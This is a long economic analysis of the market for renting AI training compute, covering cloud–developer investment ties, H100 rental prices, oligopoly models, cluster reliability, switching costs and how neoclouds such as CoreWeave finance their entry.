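The largest cloud providers have also invested in the developers that rent from them. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about three such partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report with much of the detail redacted. The report describes the contracts and possible dangers but makes no finding that anyone broke the law or that competition suffered.

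The investors gave the developers money and discounted compute. In return, they received shares in the developers or rights to part of the developers' profits, and some gained rights to be consulted about decisions. The developers also promised to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years.

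FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on compute that costs the provider $3 billion to supply. The provider has in effect paid only $3 billion for shares priced at $4 billion, so it loses less if the developer fails. It also reports $4 billion of revenue, which raises its market share even though the money was its own. The developer has in effect paid for the compute with shares.

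The partnerships have become less exclusive since the FTC's study. The table combines the investments the FTC listed with supply terms the companies announced.

| Cloud provider and developer | Publicly reported investment by January 2025 | Supply terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13.75 billion | Exclusive at the time of the study; in October 2025, OpenAI committed to another $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new compute |
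| Amazon, Anthropic | $8 billion | AWS became Anthropic's primary training partner in November 2024 |
| Google, Anthropic | $2.55 billion | Access to up to one million TPUs, announced in October 2025 |
| Amazon, OpenAI | – | $38 billion over seven years, announced in November 2025 |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | – | $30 billion of Azure compute, announced in November 2025, with a planned investment of up to $5 billion |

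OpenAI and Anthropic each now buy from more than one hyperscaler, so no single hyperscaler can cut off all of either developer's compute. But the three largest cloud providers are on both sides of most of these deals, and each has a commercial interest in OpenAI, Anthropic or both. A smaller competitor that bought compute from any of the three would be buying from a company with an interest in a rival.

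The contracts also show that market shares must be unstable with so few large customers. If OpenAI spreads its $38 billion evenly over seven years, it will pay AWS almost $1.4 billion a quarter. That is nearly 1% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and would be a much larger share of the training market alone. One developer's decision could therefore change a provider's share of the training market more than years of winning ordinary customers.

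### When do such ties add capacity, and when do they shut rivals out?

A developer's long-term commitment to rent compute can lead a provider to build capacity that would not otherwise exist. A provider that spends billions on a data centre risks finding no customers for it, and a developer that promises to rent it for years removes most of that risk. Microsoft, for example, built a supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models. Other developers lose nothing from such a deal unless the chips and electricity would otherwise have gone to them.

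Over a few months, the number of chips is roughly fixed, so any that a cloud provider's partner reserves are unavailable to everyone else. The FTC quotes one provider's internal complaint that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who were getting steep discounts and hoarding capacity. Another internal document, from 2023, described a growing number of startups that the provider could not serve because they needed chips in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. The FTC's staff did not know whether this had improved.

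Those documents show that providers gave priority to partners and other large customers during a shortage, but not that any provider turned customers away to protect its investment. Even with no investment to protect, a provider has reason to prefer a customer that will rent 10,000 chips for five years to one that wants 200 for two weeks.

Refusing to rent to a partner's rival would usually be expensive for a compute provider. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 10,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour, a provider that left the chips idle would give up $43.2 million, assuming electricity and upkeep cost 50 cents per chip-hour. If the provider is entitled to 30% of its partner's profits, the rival's absence would have to raise those profits by more than $144 million to make the refusal worthwhile. If the rival can rent an equally good cluster elsewhere, the partner gains almost nothing.

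A shortage removes both obstacles. The provider loses no revenue by refusing the rival, because it can rent the chips to the next customer in the queue, and the rival cannot rent chips elsewhere. The ties are therefore most dangerous during a shortage, which is also when long commitments are most attractive to developers. A regulator could look for cases in which a provider with free capacity refused a developer that offered the going price, since a shortage would not explain those refusals.

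Exclusive contracts can also shut out rival cloud providers. There are so few frontier developers that a new provider may need one of them as its first big customer before lenders will finance a data centre. The FTC's staff warned that exclusivity could limit other providers' expansion, which would eventually leave every developer with fewer places to rent compute. OpenAI's release from exclusivity reduces the concern, though a developer that has already promised $250 billion to one provider has less left to spend on the others.

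An investor may also learn a lot about its competitors. All three hyperscalers develop their own AI models, and the FTC found that the partnerships gave them access to information such as their partners' model performance and infrastructure needs. A provider could use this information to improve a competing product. A forecast of a developer's needs could serve that purpose and also help the provider build the right data centre in time.

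Ties that reduce competition among clouds may increase it among chip designers. Developers have to adapt their software before they can train on Amazon's Trainium chips, so Trainium could fail for lack of users even if the chips are good. When Amazon invested in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to train and deploy future models on Amazon's chips, and the two companies planned to develop later versions of the chips together. This gives Amazon a demanding customer and other developers some evidence that a frontier model can be trained without Nvidia. But the more Anthropic adapts its software to Trainium, the harder it becomes for Anthropic to leave AWS, the only cloud where the FTC found that Trainium was available.

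## What sets the price of training compute, and would more providers lower it?

Many competing clouds rent out Nvidia's chips, so the rental prices of those chips are a better guide than Trainium's to how competition affects the cost of training compute. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, has the longest public price record. In mid-2026, an hour on an H100 cost anywhere from less than $2 to more than $10, depending on the provider and the contract.

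### From an hour to five years

On-demand customers can start and stop renting compute whenever they like, and they pay only for the time they use. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. They do so only when too many of their chips are idle or almost none are. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells data on AI chips and connects buyers and sellers of compute, so it knows the market well but has an interest in it.

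Spot rental is cheaper than on-demand rental, but the provider can take the chips back at short notice. In June 2026, the average H100 price at AWS, Google and Microsoft was $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 on the spot market, according to *Spotlight* (2026). Some training jobs can cope with interruptions, but a large synchronized run would keep stopping.

A customer that reserves chips rents a fixed number for a fixed period, usually between three months and three years, and often pays about 25% in advance. At $2.35 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips for a year cost $206 million, and a 25% advance would be about $51 million. Reserving chips at $2.40 per chip-hour is cheaper than renting them on demand at $3.60 if the customer uses them more than two-thirds of the time, as a developer does during a long training run.

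The largest deals are multi-year take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for the agreed chips whether or not it uses them. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years, often for clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more, and that they help design the clusters. These contracts move the risk of falling prices from the provider to the developer. If a developer commits to 10,000 chips at $2.40 per chip-hour and the market price falls to $1.70, the developer pays $61 million a year more than a competitor that waited.

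In some of these deals, a hyperscaler rents the cluster from a neocloud and then rents it to the developer. The neocloud's chips add to the supply, but the developer still has to rent them from a hyperscaler.

A longer commitment often lowers the hourly price. In October 2026, a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server on a five-year contract, while another quote, for one year, was 87,000 yuan (SMM, *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*). But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because customers who feared a shortage would pay extra to secure chips.

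Customers with small, flexible jobs get the most varied offers. *Agora* (2025), a survey of six neoclouds and four hyperscalers, found billing by the second and separate charges for processors and memory mostly in self-service rentals. Self-service customers can leave easily, so providers have to compete for them continually, whereas a developer with a five-year contract can make providers compete only before it signs.

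### H100 prices since 2023

The table uses the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year figures show the middle half of prices from a survey of buyers and sellers. The composite index combines that survey with prices from many clouds and marketplaces and gives hyperscalers more weight.

| Period | One-year contract, per chip-hour | Composite index |
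|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

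The midpoint of the one-year range fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, as the shortage of 2023 and 2024 eased. SemiAnalysis says that providers then had plenty of chips and several neoclouds would bid for the same contract. They wanted to earn what they could before Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, made the H100 less attractive. The hyperscalers also lowered their prices, and AWS cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

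One-year prices reached their low in October 2025, and by March 2026 their midpoint had risen almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35. Many people had expected the decline to continue. That October, Cast AI, which helps customers manage cloud costs, predicted in Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* that prices would fall sharply.

SemiAnalysis traces the price rise to demand and supply. Demand grew first from people running open-weight models, then from AI agents and image and video generation. In January, memory became much more expensive, and server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Developers also renewed their contracts for old H100s, so fewer chips came back onto the market.

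The composite index hardly moved while contract prices rose. On-demand H100s were sold out from February, so their posted prices meant little because nobody could rent at them. In 2023, the index was more than twice the one-year price, so it greatly overstated what developers paid for reserved chips. Contract prices are the better measure for frontier training.

Other sources cover the months after April, but they measure different kinds of prices. Silicon Data, which tracks GPU rents, put the H100 at just under $2 in January and close to $3 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1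 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. AWS raised the price of its prepaid reservations from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data's rental rate | Just under $2 (January) | Close to $3 (August) |
| Completed neocloud rentals | – | $2.74 (October) |
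| Median advertised on-demand price | – | $3.53 (October) |
| Nebius, on demand | $3.85 (September) | $4.50 (October) |
| AWS, prepaid reservation | $5.19 (August) | $5.97 (October) |

The sources differ on how prices moved at the start of the year. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites data from Ornn, another price tracker, in which H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and rose only from May. SemiAnalysis's data show contract prices climbing steeply in the same months. The two may be tracking different kinds of rental. Both show prices ending up well above their January level. In Ornn's data, they were 35% higher in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

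Price statistics are improving, though mainly for short rentals. On 1 December, S&P Global Energy launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, including the H100. They cover on-demand and interruptible services, but not the multi-year contracts that developers sign.

### Are these prices above cost?

The cost of an H100 depends mostly on how long it stays useful. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) estimates the cost of owning one with this formula:

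Cost per hour = P × (1 − ρ) / (N × Y × 8,760) + electricity

P is the price of the server, ρ is the share of that price the owner gets back by selling it, N is the number of chips in it, Y is its life in years, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The paper uses a $400,000 server with eight chips and a resale value of 10% of its price. The hardware comes to $1.71 per chip-hour over three years, or $1.03 over five. With electricity, the paper's estimate is $1.89, close to the $1.87 a marketplace was charging.

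That formula leaves out idle time and interest. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) includes both, along with networking and building costs, and estimates a cost of $2.40 per busy hour before electricity if the chips are busy 70% of the time. The cost falls to $1.90 if they are busy 90% of the time and rises to $3.40 at 50%.

October's price of $2.74 for completed rentals is 45% above the first estimate, but only 14% above the second. The $1.70 contracts of October 2025 were below both, although hardware was cheaper then. Even a clear profit in 2026 would not prove that providers had market power, because prices in any market rise above cost when demand outgrows a fixed supply. Proving market power would require evidence that providers held chips back or avoided building more to keep prices high.

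### Ten providers, same price

The economist Antoine Cournot published the standard model of competition among a few suppliers in 1838. Each supplier decides how much to sell, given what it expects the others to sell, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Suppose the price is:

P = 10 − Q

Q is the total amount of compute for rent. Buying and installing the chips costs 2 per unit, and running costs are small enough to ignore. With n equal providers, each offers 8/(n + 1) units, and the price is:

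P = (10 + 2n) / (n + 1)

Now suppose there are only enough chips for 4 units of compute, split equally among the providers. Each provider rents out everything it has, so the price is 10 − 4 = 6 however many providers there are.

| Providers | Total compute if anyone can buy more chips | Price | Total compute if chips are limited | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4 | 6.00 |
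| 3 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 2.73 | 4 | 6.00 |

When chips are available, the second and third providers lower the price a lot, and later ones lower it less. When chips are limited, a new provider lowers the price only if it brings chips that nobody else would have installed. A fifth unit of compute would lower the price to 5, whether a new or an existing provider supplied it.

The H100's price history suggests that the price depends more on the supply of chips relative to demand than on the number of providers. Prices fell until October 2025 while new neoclouds entered and capacity grew, so that period can't separate the two effects. But SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 GPU clouds by November 2025, and contract prices still rose by almost 40% over the next few months because demand had grown faster than the number of chips.

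Cloud providers compete on price, which seems to conflict with Cournot's assumption that they choose quantities. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that the two can lead to the same result. With unlimited chips, two providers would have the price war from Stiglitz's example and end up charging their cost of 2. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, they have to build first:

1. Each provider decides how many chips to install. With two providers, each installs 2.67 units.
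2. They set their prices. At 4.67, both rent out all their chips.
3. Neither gains by charging less, because it has no more chips to rent out.
4. Neither gains by charging more, because it would lose more from idle chips than it earned from the higher price.

The price is therefore 4.67, as in Cournot's model. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere objected in 1986 that this result depends on an assumption about which customers get the cheaper provider's compute, and that competition is fiercer under other plausible assumptions. Large developers can also bargain, which neither model allows for. Both points suggest that prices could be lower than in the table when chips are available, but fiercer competition and bargaining don't add chips during a shortage.

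The same model explains why prices could collapse. If ten providers overestimated demand and installed 9 units in total, the price would be 1, half of what the chips cost. The providers would still rent the chips out, because they had already paid for them. Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, made this argument in October 2026, comparing AI chips with the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies overbuilt around 2000. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* notes that rents at the time showed no sign of a glut.

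### Chips, memory and power

The limited-chips columns better matched conditions in 2026. By July, the best GPUs and the high-bandwidth memory they need were sold out for the rest of the year, according to Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026). In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia named power, grid connections, memory and chip-making capacity as limits.

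Builders added data-centre space quickly, but customers took it just as fast. The worldwide capacity of rented data centres reached 77 gigawatts by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 51 for all of 2025, yet the vacant share fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, according to DatacenterHawk research figures in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). In Asia and the Pacific, neoclouds were paying more to get power sooner, which raises costs without adding compute when they bid against each other for the same building.

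A severe shortage can also leave customers unable to rent chips even when they offer a high price. In September 2026, a customer in China offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months, about a fifth more than the average rent in the Yangtze River Delta, and found nothing available, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. Another provider with spare chips would help such a customer even without lowering the price.

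Chip designers and manufacturers may receive much of what developers pay during a shortage. In the example with 4 units of compute, the clouds pay 2 per unit and charge 6. If more clouds compete for the same chips, Nvidia can raise its price until the clouds' costs approach 6, and developers will still pay 6. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026. CoreWeave's operating margin fell sharply in 2025, which is consistent with Nvidia taking most of the gains, though CoreWeave was also spending heavily on growth.

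SpaceX is the clearest case of an entrant that brought its own capacity. It owns clusters for its Grok chatbot but now rents compute to Grok's competitors. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and that Google pays about $920 million a month. A developer that owns compute can therefore end up renting it to rivals if the price is high enough.

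In late November 2026, SpaceX reportedly cut the price of smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic was also reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX was offering them at around $5 when the going rate was $6.53. A week earlier, Musk had said that Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX. If the report is right, the cuts came from a provider that had chips to rent out and more arriving the next year. This is evidence that spare capacity lowers prices, and a long-established provider in the same position might have made the same cuts.

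### Who gets Nvidia's chips?

When chips are scarce, Nvidia's decisions about whom to supply help determine which clouds can compete. Large customers order up to three years ahead, according to Cast AI, so a new cloud may have to wait a long time behind them even if it can pay.

*Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, published by a company that lends to GPU owners, claims that Nvidia had committed its Blackwell production to hyperscalers through mid-2026. This is weak evidence of favouritism. The claim rests partly on Nvidia's statements that demand would exceed supply and that customers had made large advance purchases, but those statements don't show who received the chips. Hyperscalers may also have ordered first and in the largest amounts.

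Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. Holding chips back from those customers prevents waste, but it favours companies that already have buildings and power.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to help neoclouds, because the hyperscalers design chips that compete with its own. In November 2026, it had $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds, down from $36 billion, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). The commitments take effect only if the neoclouds find the financing to buy the equipment. Nvidia's support, like its deliveries, can thus influence which neoclouds survive.

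How Nvidia divides its chips among clouds has little effect on the price of compute during a severe shortage. In the example with 4 units of compute, the price is 6 whether Nvidia supplies one cloud or ten. With 6 units, three equal clouds would rent out everything at a price of 4, but a single cloud would earn more by leaving one unit idle and charging 5. Supplying many clouds therefore helps developers most once the shortage eases, if enough of those clouds survive until then.

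### The price of a useful hour

A developer needs hours in which its training run makes progress, so it should compare providers on this basis:

Price per useful hour = price per chip-hour / share of time that is useful

A cluster that costs $2.00 per chip-hour and is useful 80% of the time costs $2.50 per useful chip-hour, while one that costs $2.30 and is useful 95% of the time costs $2.42. For a run that needs 10,000 chips for 90 days of useful work, the cluster with the higher hourly price saves about $1.7 million. It also finishes in 95 days instead of 113, and those 18 days could be worth far more than the $1.7 million.

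Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) points out that if each network link fails once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure about every 26 minutes. With 10,000 links, the average gap is 4.4 hours. The share of time the cluster does useful work then depends heavily on how quickly the job recovers. If each failure takes up an hour in repeated work and repairs, the 10,000-link cluster is useful 81% of the time, compared with 95% if it takes up a quarter of an hour. Two providers with identical hardware can therefore differ as much as the two in the price comparison.

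Measurements from real clusters cover a similar range:

- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on effective training. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions.
- When Meta trained its older OPT-175B model, 56% of the training time went on dealing with failures, according to research cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).
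- *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform with about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. Between March and July 2025, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours, and the share of hardware failures from which the system recovered automatically rose from 43% to 98%.

The last example suggests that an operator can greatly improve a cluster within months, although new hardware may also become more reliable as early faults are found. These studies show how much reliability can vary, but none compares rival clouds running the same job, so they don't show which provider a developer should choose.

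Some faults slow a chip or a link without stopping it, which slows the whole synchronized run. Slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average in one study cited in *MCCL*. An uptime guarantee that covers only stopped machines would not compensate the customer for these slowdowns, so a well-drafted contract would also set a minimum training speed.

### Does quality earn a higher price?

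Customers can compare providers using ClusterMAX, a ranking by SemiAnalysis. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rates 84 GPU clouds and puts each in one of five tiers, from Underperform to Platinum. SemiAnalysis bases the ratings on its own hands-on tests, a survey of more than 140 customers and information from the providers. Hedgehog, a networking company, lists the ten criteria as security, lifecycle, orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability.

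The tests include measuring useful output, causing failures to see how a cluster recovers, and checking security. In theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos, who works on the ranking, warns that some providers have significant security gaps. Customers are less likely to notice these gaps than a slow network, so outside checks are especially useful for security.

SemiAnalysis brokers deals between customers and some of the clouds it could rate, which is a potential conflict of interest. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that none of the firm's pay depends on the ratings. Customers can also check a rating by running their own trial jobs. The ranking reflects the perspective of an average business customer, so a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips may weigh the criteria differently.

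List prices suggest a large premium for quality. CoreWeave advertises itself as the only cloud to have earned SemiAnalysis's Platinum rating three times (*SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*). According to Spheron's own comparison, CoreWeave charges $6.16 an hour for an on-demand H100, while Spheron, a smaller provider, charges $2.65. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that hyperscalers charged about $7 to $11 in September 2026 and specialist clouds about $2 to $3.50.

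Differences in useful time alone cannot justify price gaps that large. If the $2.65 chips were useful only 80% of the time, a useful hour would cost $3.31, so a cluster that never failed would be worth $3.31 an hour by that measure. The rest of CoreWeave's price might pay for a better network, support and security, or few customers might pay the full list price. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year contracts and offers discounts of up to 60%. At the full discount, its H100 would cost $2.46, less than Spheron's list price.

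A fair test would compare contracts for the same chip, number of chips and rental length at clouds in different tiers, but providers keep those prices private. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Musk's claim that large, well-connected clusters are becoming more expensive while prices fall for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. Musk sells large clusters, so he benefits if customers believe this. If he is right, a new neocloud with 1,000 chips would add competition where prices are already falling, but would do little for a developer that needs 10,000 on one fast network.

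## How easily can a developer change cloud provider, and a new provider enter?

A developer that needs 10,000 chips on one fast network has few providers to choose from, and switching between them can be slow and expensive. Its options also depend on whether new providers can raise enough money to build clusters of that size.

### Few cloud customers ever switch

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). Using several clouds at once is more common, especially among large customers, but they still tend to spend most of their money with one provider. Ofcom's earlier *Cloud services market study final report* found that providers compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time.

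The CMA found that many customers think the costs of moving to another cloud outweigh the benefits, so a low switching rate doesn't necessarily mean that customers are satisfied. Clouds have different features and interfaces, so customers can't easily compare them or replace one with another. Data takes time to travel between clouds, and skills that staff learned on one may be of little use on another. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* explains that the authority may give more weight to customers who have switched or considered it, because customers who are new to the cloud have little experience to judge from.

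Most of this evidence comes from ordinary businesses rather than AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have added providers while keeping their old ones, which is much easier than switching. If a developer's need for compute doubles every year, it can invite bids for half of next year's chips without moving anything, so providers have to compete for it almost as if it were a new customer. The developer loses this advantage if its growth slows, or if the new chips have to join an existing cluster for one synchronized run.

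### What it costs to move a training run

Suppose a developer stores 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of training data and saved models, and its provider charges an egress fee of 5 cents per gigabyte. Moving everything out costs $500,000. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour costs $219 million, so the fee is about 0.2% of the rental cost. Even copying all the data out ten times would cost only about 2%.

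A developer that switches cloud provider may not have to pay to move its data out. Microsoft says it has abolished egress fees worldwide for customers who switch clouds, and AWS now offers free egress to UK customers who switch services, according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. In 2025, CoreWeave launched a storage service with no egress fees, according to Moomoo's *CoreWeave Q3 2025 earnings conference call*.

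A startup that stores 1 petabyte and spends $200,000 a year on cloud services would pay $50,000 to leave at the same rate, a quarter of its annual bill. The CMA also found that egress fees are highest relative to spending for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Its estimates are probably too low for these customers, because *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* compares the cost of moving all of a customer's data once with the customer's annual cloud spending. That spending includes services unrelated to the data, and a customer that runs both clouds during the move may pay egress fees repeatedly.

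A developer's larger costs come after the data arrives. Its engineers must adapt the software to the new provider's storage and scheduling systems, then check that thousands of chips work together reliably. The table shows how these costs could add up to the $5.4 million in the earlier example of a developer changing providers.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | 10 petabytes at 5 cents per gigabyte | $0.5m |
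| Adapting the software | Eight engineers for two months | $0.7m |
| Testing the new cluster | All 10,000 chips for one week | $4.2m |
| Total | | $5.4m |

Testing accounts for more than three-quarters of the total, so free egress would help this developer much less than a free trial. If running costs are 50 cents per chip-hour, a rival with idle chips would spend about $0.8 million to provide the week that would otherwise cost the developer $4.2 million. During a shortage, no provider has 10,000 idle chips. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company's near-term capacity was effectively sold out, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026).

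### Changing the chip as well as the cloud

Moving from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's or Google's is harder, because the developer has to rewrite programs that depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. Suppose this takes 50 engineers six months and costs $12.5 million. If the new chips then do 10% less work for the first year because their software is less refined, the developer loses another $21.9 million of a $219 million contract. Together these costs come to 39 cents per chip-hour, so switching would pay off within a year only if an equally powerful chip rented for less than $2.11 an hour.

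Rewriting code for another kind of chip costs about the same however many chips a developer uses. Spread over a year's use, that is 14 cents per chip-hour for 10,000 chips and 1.4 cents for 100,000. The largest developers can therefore most easily afford to use several kinds of chip, and Anthropic has supply agreements for both Amazon's and Google's. A small developer will probably stay with Nvidia.

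CUDA makes Nvidia harder to replace, but it increases competition among the clouds that rent out Nvidia's chips, because a developer can move most of its CUDA programs from one of these clouds to another.

### Contracts, prepayments and shares

Long contracts are a more serious obstacle. A developer with two years left on a take-or-pay contract for 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each owes $438 million, even if it moves to another cloud. If a rival offers equally good chips at $1.50, switching adds $263 million to that bill. If the developer could sublet its old chips at the market price of $1.50, it would recover enough to pay for the new ones. The right to pass on unused chips can therefore matter more than the length of the contract. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for the first quarter, mentions customers' committed capacity that CoreWeave has the right to resell, and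 the company allows for possible resale when it estimates future revenue.

The CMA found that agreements to spend a minimum amount on a cloud are widespread but do not harm competition, because rivals can still compete against them profitably. This is less reassuring for frontier training, because a developer that has committed its whole training budget to one cluster has none left to spend with a rival until the contract ends, whereas a business that has promised AWS a minimum spend can still place additional work elsewhere.

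Prepayments also make it harder for customers to switch providers. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, mostly from billing customers before it delivered their compute. A customer that wanted to leave would have to get its money back or use up the compute it had paid for. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) said it expected about $9 billion in further prepayments and deposits within three months.

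Cloud credits, which providers give new customers to spend on their services, similarly tie customers to a provider until the credits run out. The CMA noted that smaller providers may be unable to match the credits from Microsoft, AWS and Google. It did not think credits were harming competition in 2025, but said they could if their value grew or their scope changed.

Some developers and clouds also own shares in each other. The hyperscalers took stakes in developers, and in March 2025 CoreWeave issued about 9 million shares, then worth $350 million, to a customer that had agreed to buy AI infrastructure services. That customer gains if CoreWeave does well, which gives it a reason to stay, but only while it keeps the shares. Amazon's investment in Anthropic is a stronger tie because, as part of the deal, Anthropic agreed to use and help develop Amazon's chips.

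Software licences mainly affect the parts of a developer's business other than model training. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for its software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. In most cases, customers who already have licences for certain Microsoft products cannot use those licences on AWS or Google. The CMA concluded that this partly explains why customers use some of these products disproportionately on Azure. A developer that uses this software may find it cheaper to keep those parts of its business on Azure.

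### How the neoclouds got in

The CMA considers the barriers to entering cloud infrastructure substantial. A provider has to spend heavily on data centres, networks and servers, and most of that money is a sunk cost. Larger providers have lower average costs, and many customers want a broad range of services. Neoclouds still needed chips, buildings and money, but they largely avoided the need for a broad range of services by selling mainly AI compute. Developers buying AI compute care much more about the cluster than about how many other products the provider offers.

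CoreWeave raised much of its money in roughly this way:

1. A large customer commits to renting compute for several years.
2. A CoreWeave subsidiary borrows money to buy and install the equipment.
3. CoreWeave leases a data centre with enough power.
4. The customer's payments repay the loan.

In March 2026, a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion. According to CoreWeave, the lenders have first claim on substantially all of the subsidiary's assets but, with limited exceptions, no claim on the rest of the company. The amount the subsidiary can borrow depends on the price of the equipment and on whether projected income would cover the repayments.

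Equipment loans have become cheaper as lenders have gained experience with them. CoreWeave paid an effective interest rate of 15% on its oldest outstanding equipment loan and 7% on the one from March 2026. On a chip that costs $50,000 including its share of the server, the difference is $4,000 in the first year, or 46 cents an hour. A newcomer paying the higher rate could hardly undercut a provider paying the lower one. Hyperscalers pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generate (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*), so they don't have to persuade a lender first, though their shareholders expect a return on that cash.

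CoreWeave's accounts show how much money entry on a large scale requires.

| Measure | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7bn | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Operating profit | $0.2bn | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Net interest expense | $0.8bn | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Debt | About $47bn | November 2026 |
| Contracted future revenue | $132.5bn | End of September 2026 |
| Capital spending | $37–39bn | Forecast for 2026 |

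CoreWeave's forecast capital spending is almost three times its expected revenue for the year. Its debt was $25 billion at the end of March, so the debt nearly doubled in just over seven months.

The contracts behind this borrowing are long. At the end of March, CoreWeave had contracts to deliver another $98.8 billion of services. It expected to earn 36% of that within two years, another 39% in the following two, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. In the third quarter, it closed a $2.6 billion loan that it described as its first designed for shorter customer contracts. If other lenders follow, neoclouds could build more capacity for small developers that can't sign multi-year contracts.

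Equipment manufacturers and customers have also helped finance CoreWeave. Manufacturers had financed $4.7 billion of its purchases by the end of March. In the third quarter, customers advanced it $2.1 billion, more than its operations generated in cash, according to Global Data Center Hub. A large developer can therefore help create another cloud provider by paying early, which a small developer usually can't afford to do.

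### A few very large customers

*Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports what share of CoreWeave's revenue came from its largest customers in recent quarters. The first-quarter figures come from CoreWeave's own filing.

| Quarter | Largest customer | Second-largest customer |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 72% | Under 10% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 67% | Under 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 45% | 20% |
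| Second quarter of 2026 | 36% | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 30% | 24% |

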